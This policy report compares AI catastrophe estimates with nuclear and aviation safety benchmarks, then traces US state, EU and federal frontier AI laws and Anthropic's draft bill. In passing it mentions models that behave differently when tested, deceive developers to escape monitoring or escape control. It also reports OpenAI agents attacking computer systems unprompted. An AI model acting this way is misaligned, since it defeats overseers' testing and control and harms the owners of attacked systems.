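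All three regulators had binding powers before they had these numbers. For American nuclear power, the gap was 32 years. A legislature can therefore create an AI regulator without first agreeing on an acceptable probability.

### Comparing the AI estimate with a reactor

Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5%, on average. If the risk stayed constant, the annual probability would be:

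1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7% a year

That is about 470 times the NRC's core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Even a sceptic's estimate of a 1% chance over five years would be about 20 times the benchmark.

However, the factor of 470 compares a risk to the whole world with a risk at one reactor. The world has more than 400 power reactors. The result changes greatly if the comparison covers 400 of them, each exactly at the NRC's level:

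| Nuclear event | Chance per year | How many times higher the AI estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one reactor | 0.01% | 470 |
| Core damage at any of 400 reactors | 3.9% | 1.2 |
| Large release from any of 400 reactors | 0.04% | 120 |

Each of these ratios compares unequal harms. Core damage may release very little radiation, as at Three Mile Island, while the AI panel considered events that could kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A nuclear accident can reach the financial threshold, as Fukushima did in 2011, but most core damage would do far less harm.

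The two kinds of estimate are also made differently. Engineers calculate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and an inspector can check many of those rates separately. The 21.5% is an average of beliefs that varied widely. It is also an estimate of the risk if nobody adds new safeguards, whereas the NRC's benchmark is a target for plants to meet. The assumption of a constant annual risk is doubtful too, because AI models are becoming more capable.

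The estimate is still relevant to whether governments should act. Even if the panel overestimated the risk a hundredfold, the annual chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.05%. At a million deaths per catastrophe, that would average nearly 500 deaths a year. But a regulator can't use the estimate to decide which model to block, because the panel did not divide the risk among developers or models.

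### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Developers mostly avoid stating an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Their safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require extra safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies define these thresholds for cyberattacks.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. In Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the test is whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a possible category without setting a threshold.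 It dropped the category in February 2026 but continued to test for the ability.

OpenAI's question is easier to answer in a laboratory because testers can watch what the model does. Google DeepMind's question is closer to what the public cares about, but to answer it someone must estimate how many criminals would use the model and how much damage they would do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even though Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger.

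A model's marginal risk is the additional harm it causes, so it depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose that without AI, criminals would attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 1% would succeed, and each success would cost $10 million. The annual loss would be $100 million. If criminals with access to a new model attempted 2,000 attacks a year and 2% succeeded, the annual loss would be $400 million, and the model's marginal risk would be $300 million a year.

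If competitors' models already let the criminals make 1,900 attacks with the same 2% success rate, however, the loss before the new release is $380 million and the new model's marginal risk is only $20 million. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, while OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account. OpenAI's approach has some logic, since holding back one model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer measures its model against the others, each can report a small marginal risk even after their models have together quadrupled the losses. A legal limit on marginal risk would therefore need to specify the baseline.

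### Proposals for measurable limits

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could audit. For misuse, they would multiply the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per successful attack, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They would also adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. A model whose weights anyone can download would usually count as more dangerous than the same model behind a company's controls, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

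For cyberattacks, the researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this by 0.2% would add $1 billion a year. That is as much damage as a single incident must cause to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, yet nobody could detect such a small change in so uncertain a total. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative, and found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. For automated AI research, they would check whether a model had sped up progress beyond its earlier trend, rather than estimate harm.

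*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems more like aircraft. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure rate and define the conditions in which the system must work. Testers would then make many small random changes to the system's inputs and calculate a statistical upper bound on how often it fails. They wouldn't need access to its internal workings. Levy and Perl demonstrated the approach on an automatic braking system.

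This could work well for a system with a narrow job and a clear definition of failure. It is much less suitable for the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, and Levy and Perl say it does not measure vulnerability to malicious attacks. Suppose a safeguard fails on one prompt in 10,000. By simple counting, testers would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than one in 10,000. A criminal who could automatically try 30,000 independent prompts would have a 95% chance of getting past the same safeguard.

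The statistical method can use fewer tests by fitting a curve to the results, but the results don't always follow the assumed shape, including in some tests of language models. A low failure rate also doesn't show that the designers specified the right behaviour. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main aviation standard. However, 346 people died in 737 MAX crashes in which the flight-control software MCAS worked as designed.

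### Why AI risk is hard to measure

The regulators who developed the aviation limit could start with a known accident rate. Frontier AI has no comparable rate because it has not caused a catastrophe on the scale the expert panel considered. Smaller incidents may help researchers estimate how often criminals use AI or how often safeguards fail, but they are a weaker guide to a rare disaster that might happen in a different way.

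Tests of a model's abilities can fill part of the gap, but they soon become outdated. Once models can complete every task in a test, the test no longer shows which model is more dangerous. Results can also depend on details that should not matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5–20% of cases.

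Unlike an aircraft part, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Repeating the same test thousands of times would then make the result more precise but not more accurate. Testers can make tests more realistic or monitor the model after release, but monitoring may come too late to prevent the first serious harm.

The hardest problem may be that nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can often specify how a system might fail and set bounds on those failures, but that a general-purpose AI system operates in too many situations for this. The British calculation for aircraft needed only a rough count of possible catastrophic failures,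 but an AI regulator would struggle to defend even an arbitrary count.

The difference between AI and reactors is partly one of degree, since the accident at Three Mile Island also surprised the experts. But the reactor's containment building kept most of the radiation inside. If a criminal steals a model's weights and removes its safeguards, the developer has no similar last barrier.

AI researchers have no standard method for dealing with these problems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some emerging AI safety practices conflict with established risk management.

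### Safety cases without an agreed probability

A regulator can require a safety case instead of a number. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, an international nuclear standard, requires the operator to write a safety assessment, have it independently verified and submit it to the regulator for licensing. An AI developer could similarly explain which dangerous tasks its model can perform, which safeguards prevent harm and what evidence shows that they work.

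Regulators already set safety requirements without a probability when they can't calculate one. The FAA cannot calculate the probability of every situation that might force passengers to evacuate an aircraft, so it requires specific design features or reliability tests for some emergency equipment. For software too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, with stricter requirements where an error could do more harm. The United States also licensed reactors for two decades before the Reactor Safety Study.

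A safety case may also include numbers. EDF's *Review of PSA results*, part of a safety report for a reactor design proposed for Britain, compares the reactor's calculated risk with the regulator's targets. For an AI model, the developer could report how often a safeguard failed in tests, without claiming to know the chance of a global catastrophe.

The method depends on people looking honestly for weaknesses. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AI developer with a profitable model to release could make the same mistake, so a regulator would need the expertise to challenge the developer's argument and the right to examine the evidence behind it.

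A safety case also does not remove every disagreement about probability. A cheap precaution may be worthwhile whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.01%, but delaying a major model for a year is much harder to justify at the lower figure. Under a rule that developers must do whatever is "reasonably practicable", a regulator would have to settle that dispute.

Anthropic's risk report of July 2026 resembles an informal safety case for one danger, misalignment. METR reviewed the report and thought its conclusion was probably right but inadequately supported. A regulator could cite METR's review to block the model's release if the law required the developer to prove that the model was safe, but the review would give the regulator little basis for doing so if it had to prove that the model was dangerous.

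## Which binding AI laws grew out of developers' own commitments?

Starting in 2025, California, New York and Illinois turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty by requiring the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks. Developers had written the first frameworks in 2023, and in 2024 they jointly promised that all of them would have one. The European Union has a similar requirement, which grew only partly out of developers' commitments.

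### From company policies to a joint promise

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company could rewrite its policy whenever it liked.

Later that May, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit of governments and companies in Seoul, as Jackson and colleagues report. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. These would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below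 those thresholds, which is a stronger duty than any in the American state laws that followed.

The companies only partly kept the promise. By 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20, but METR found only 12 published frameworks. According to Anterola and colleagues, nine of the 12 contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. The other four companies had not said when they would stop developing a model, and no government could penalise them for it.

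### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to impose stronger duties. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later law, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down completely before training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance.

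A developer whose model caused harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing had cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

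Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But in his veto message he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also called for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

### What California enacted instead

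After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they managed risk and others would check. The group cited the example of tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he had expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

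SB 53 openly builds on the companies' own policies. According to its findings, as given on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

Besides publishing a framework and following it, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new model. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

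SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so on a plain reading, a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a frontier model until someone was hurt. The law also leaves out most near misses, which aviation's confidential reporting system covers. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

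Legislators had weakened the bill shortly before its final passage. To answer opponents' concerns, they dropped yearly independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

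Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, after these changes. It wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and that without a law companies might cut their safety programmes to compete. This is the common-rule argument for regulation, but Anthropic would have to change little because it already did most of what the law required. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had agreed to the European code or to federal safety testing.

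TechNet and two other trade groups still wanted amendments. They argued that a small developer could also build a dangerous model, and that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. That penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company classed as large.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served a subpoena for evidence in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

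California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could rest on SB 53's ban on false statements, older consumer protection laws or both. The case will show how much force SB 53 has only if the court rules on the duties in that law.

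### New York weakened its law and Illinois added an audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

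The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases. It also cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and delayed the law's start until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

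Anthropic had taken no position on the stronger version in June 2025, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version that Hochul signed. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill who was running for Congress.

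New York's amended act, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules and charge large developers for the office's costs.

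A large developer also may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The act doesn't let the office reject a statement because a model is unsafe, so the requirement doesn't work as a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois, by contrast, followed the other states' model but added the yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, less than ten months after California enacted a law without audits. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow later. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass this law too.

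### Europe's stronger duty

The European Union did not start from company frameworks. Negotiators agreed on the main terms of its AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duty to reduce risk goes beyond the three American laws, although the Act does not set a limit on how much risk may remain.

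Company frameworks became important at the next stage, when the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it to show developers how they could comply. Developers that sign must write a framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks to be within that level. The company therefore still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

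Some developers had sought lighter rules. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied against classing general-purpose systems as "high-risk", and in 2023 the French company Mistral argued against strict rules for the underlying models. The French, German and Italian governments then proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had all signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but it must still comply with the Act.

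The duties for new models began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the three states gave its officials.

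| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties besides a framework | Highest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
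| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | In force for new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

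### What became compulsory

The three American laws mostly require what the leading developers already did or had promised to do. They leave out the strongest part of the Seoul promise, which was to hold back a model whose risks were too high. The legislatures of California and New York had each passed a bill that barred unreasonably risky releases, but California's governor vetoed the bill and New York's governor negotiated the ban out of hers.

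Before these laws, a developer could abandon its framework without legal consequences. A large developer in California no longer can, but it can still weaken the framework. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy a month after SB 53 took effect. The practical effect may have been small, but SB 53 allows larger cuts in the same way.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a broken promise but not for a weak one. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is therefore legally safer than a promise to delay a release by three months.

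### A first step or a ceiling

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the law "a critical first step". It argues that compulsory disclosure can give governments the evidence to write better rules. Without that evidence, they risk entrenching bad rules by acting too early or leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting too long. Amodei gives much the same reason for Anthropic's support of disclosure laws in 2025, and now says that the risks are clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation".

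Amodei's change of position only weakly supports this view of the laws, because his main evidence is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic itself built and tested, rather than anything state officials learned from companies' reports. California's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. It will combine incidents and leave out companies' names, and it may contain very little because the law defines incidents narrowly.

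A less favourable reading is that the laws fix regulation at the level the industry prefers. Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 53 would formalise existing practice, and New York then weakened its stricter law to nearly the same level. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. Once several states share a model, opponents of stricter rules can present it as the settled standard.

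Publishing a framework could also protect a developer from stronger forms of accountability. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. An injured person could then no longer hold such a developer liable for carelessness alone. SB 53, by contrast, expressly preserves developers' duties under other laws.

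The experts and the industry are also closely connected. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has moved to OpenAI. Companies want to hire the few people with the necessary expertise, so these moves don't show that the experts' advice was biased, but they make outside checks on it more important.

The industry-preference reading explains the final California and New York laws better, because legislators removed the provisions that would have constrained developers most. It explains the Illinois law less well. If disclosure is a first step toward stricter rules, other states are likely to copy the Illinois audit requirement or tighten their definitions once officials have a few years of reports. Congress could also preempt state law before there is time to find out.

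### How a forecast from early 2025 turned out

In January and February 2025, after the veto of SB 1047 but before any of the three state laws, the research organisation RAND asked 24 US-based experts about ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Over three rounds, the experts rated the desirability and feasibility of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. The resulting paper, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), concludes that progress might depend on states and on voluntary measures.

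Events have so far matched this forecast. Three states have passed binding frontier AI laws, Congress has not, and the companies' safety agreement of September 2026 has stayed voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three state laws amount to "essentially a national framework" even without Congress. But less than two years of the forecast period have passed, and California's legislature had already passed a frontier AI bill in 2024, so state action was fairly easy to foresee.

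The experts did less well on mandatory audits, which they put among the least promising measures, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Illinois made audits mandatory about 17 months later, which is evidence against the experts' doubts about feasibility. Their doubts about whether audits are worth having can't be tested until auditors begin work in 2028.

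## What do AI companies ask for when they ask to be regulated?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a law that would let the US government block dangerous AI models. Four months later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety campaigners complained that the bill would make such models harder to stop. The two proposals show how much a call for regulation can change when a company turns it into legal text.

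### From disclosure to a power to block

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly asked for disclosure laws. Drawing on the company's experience with its own safety framework, Amodei thought a law written too early would probably require the wrong precautions. He writes that if the requirements were a fixed list, the ones that matter little could easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list might leave out some of the largest risks.

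In his June essay, Amodei instead proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would test frontier models for the four dangers he lists. The framework his company published with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would each hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

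Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The framework gives no percentage, but a 1% fine on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $200 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The essay is less clear about who would bear the burden of proof. In one passage Amodei writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which would put the burden on the developer, as it is on an aircraft manufacturer. In his list of proposals, however, the government could block a model if it found the risks unacceptable after an outside assessment, which suggests that the burden would fall on officials. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A bill would have to settle these points, and a company could support terms that favour it without contradicting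 the essay.

### What other developers have supported

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June. It proposed evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders could compare, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, although they are presented as a list. A developer gives up little by endorsing compulsory evaluation if nobody can yet carry it out.

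The other large developers' positions are easier to judge from their responses to California's SB 1047 and the European code of practice. Google opposed SB 1047 but signed the code. Microsoft also signed the code, while Meta opposed the bill and refused to sign the code. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, and Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, so his company may object less to safety duties than to the rest of the code.

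Amodei described the private side of these disputes in a long post on X in early December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation. He recalls that all the big companies disliked SB 1047 far more than most legislation. He says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill and tried to soften the industry's opposition, but the other companies found even the amended bill too strict. In 2025, he says, the sponsor of SB 53 had to weaken the bill so that at least one large developer other than Anthropic would be "at least neutral". This account makes Anthropic look good, but it is consistent with the public record of who opposed SB 1047. If it is right, the companies' shared concern about catastrophe did little to help either bill, and their objections limited what could pass.

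### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier AI came from Congress, not a company. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp reports that it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them. President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

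The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who works on policy at the research organisation LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall unless Congress changed it.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the same wider framework. The sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial modification after the original training.

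The bill places more duties on larger developers. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Unlike California's revenue test, a spending test can cover a well-funded laboratory before it has much revenue. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists duties that include risk-management frameworks and model cards, which describe a model and its test results. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents promptly.

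Licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers' safety frameworks and how they govern and monitor risk. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power would cover a model's development as well as its release.

In return, states would lose much of their power over frontier AI. BillTrack50 explains that the bill would displace state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. That would include most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect consumers and children.

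The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass this one by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI law. President Trump has dismissed such calls, however, and could veto a bill.

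### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe its main terms, which differ both from the FRONTIER Act and from what Amodei had proposed in June:

| | Anthropic's proposals, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
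|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies with a licence | Private bodies that register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against abuse | The Secretary of Commerce, who must defend the order if the developer challenges it | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
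| Grounds for blocking | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes |
| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Displaced on the same subjects, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

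The draft's grounds for blocking cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. They do not include automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, although other parts of the draft deal with it.

Under the draft, a developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock objected that without a licensing system, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The payment rule would not prevent this, because a developer that disliked a strict review could hire someone else the next year. With licensing, the government could at least remove an evaluator that approved everything.

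The court procedure also favours developers. The Commerce Department would have to make its own case that a model was dangerous, separately from anything the evaluator had found, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but only the developer's lawyers could cite the text of the law to support their side.

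The draft would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. It would also displace state laws, leaving only Congress able to strengthen the rules. Hashim considers this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaint that policymaking moves too slowly for AI.

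Critics found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praises its rules on company security and says it addresses containment failures and the risks of automated research. These provisions would require real work from developers. But a model's theft or escape is often only the start of the harm, and officials would still have to go to court to stop a model's use.

### Anthropic's replies

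Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer reply. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises that reply at length.

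Cimino said that the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption section to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds for harm came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

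Cimino compared the draft's approach to blocking with existing rules for urgent workplace dangers, under which the government can ask a court to act. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that a judge can issue a temporary order in such a case before hearing from the employer. He also objected to the comparison because a workplace accident does limited harm, while a loss of control over AI might be permanent. He wants officials to stop the model first and argue about it in court afterwards. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, because the Secretary's order would take effect before any challenge.

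Amodei went further in December, in reply to a post in which Bullock had said Anthropic should now be judged by its actions. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as if it were a complete bill, and making its preemption too broad. He also said he had never read the text, because it wasn't a serious attempt to get a bill passed. In a real attempt, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress.

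If this is true, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei himself wants, and better evidence of how far a company's lobbying can depart from its chief executive's essays without his noticing. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has always advocated the same things in private as in its published proposals. But his list of mistakes omits the change in the rules for evaluators, who were supposed to work under government authorisation and inspection in June but could certify themselves in October.

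He also defended making officials justify a block in court. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion may never develop a rigorous procedure, and so may approve more than an agency that has to explain its decisions to a judge. This is a reasonable point, but the history of medicines counts against requiring officials to win in court before blocking a model. When the FDA had to prove its cases against products already on sale, it spent ten years removing false tuberculosis claims from a single remedy. Judges can also review a block after it takes effect, so the agency would still have to explain its decision, but the model would not stay in use in the meantime.

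### How the requests have grown since June

While the draft was circulating, Amodei publicly asked for more than it contained. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow down improvements in their models so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. The attack did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

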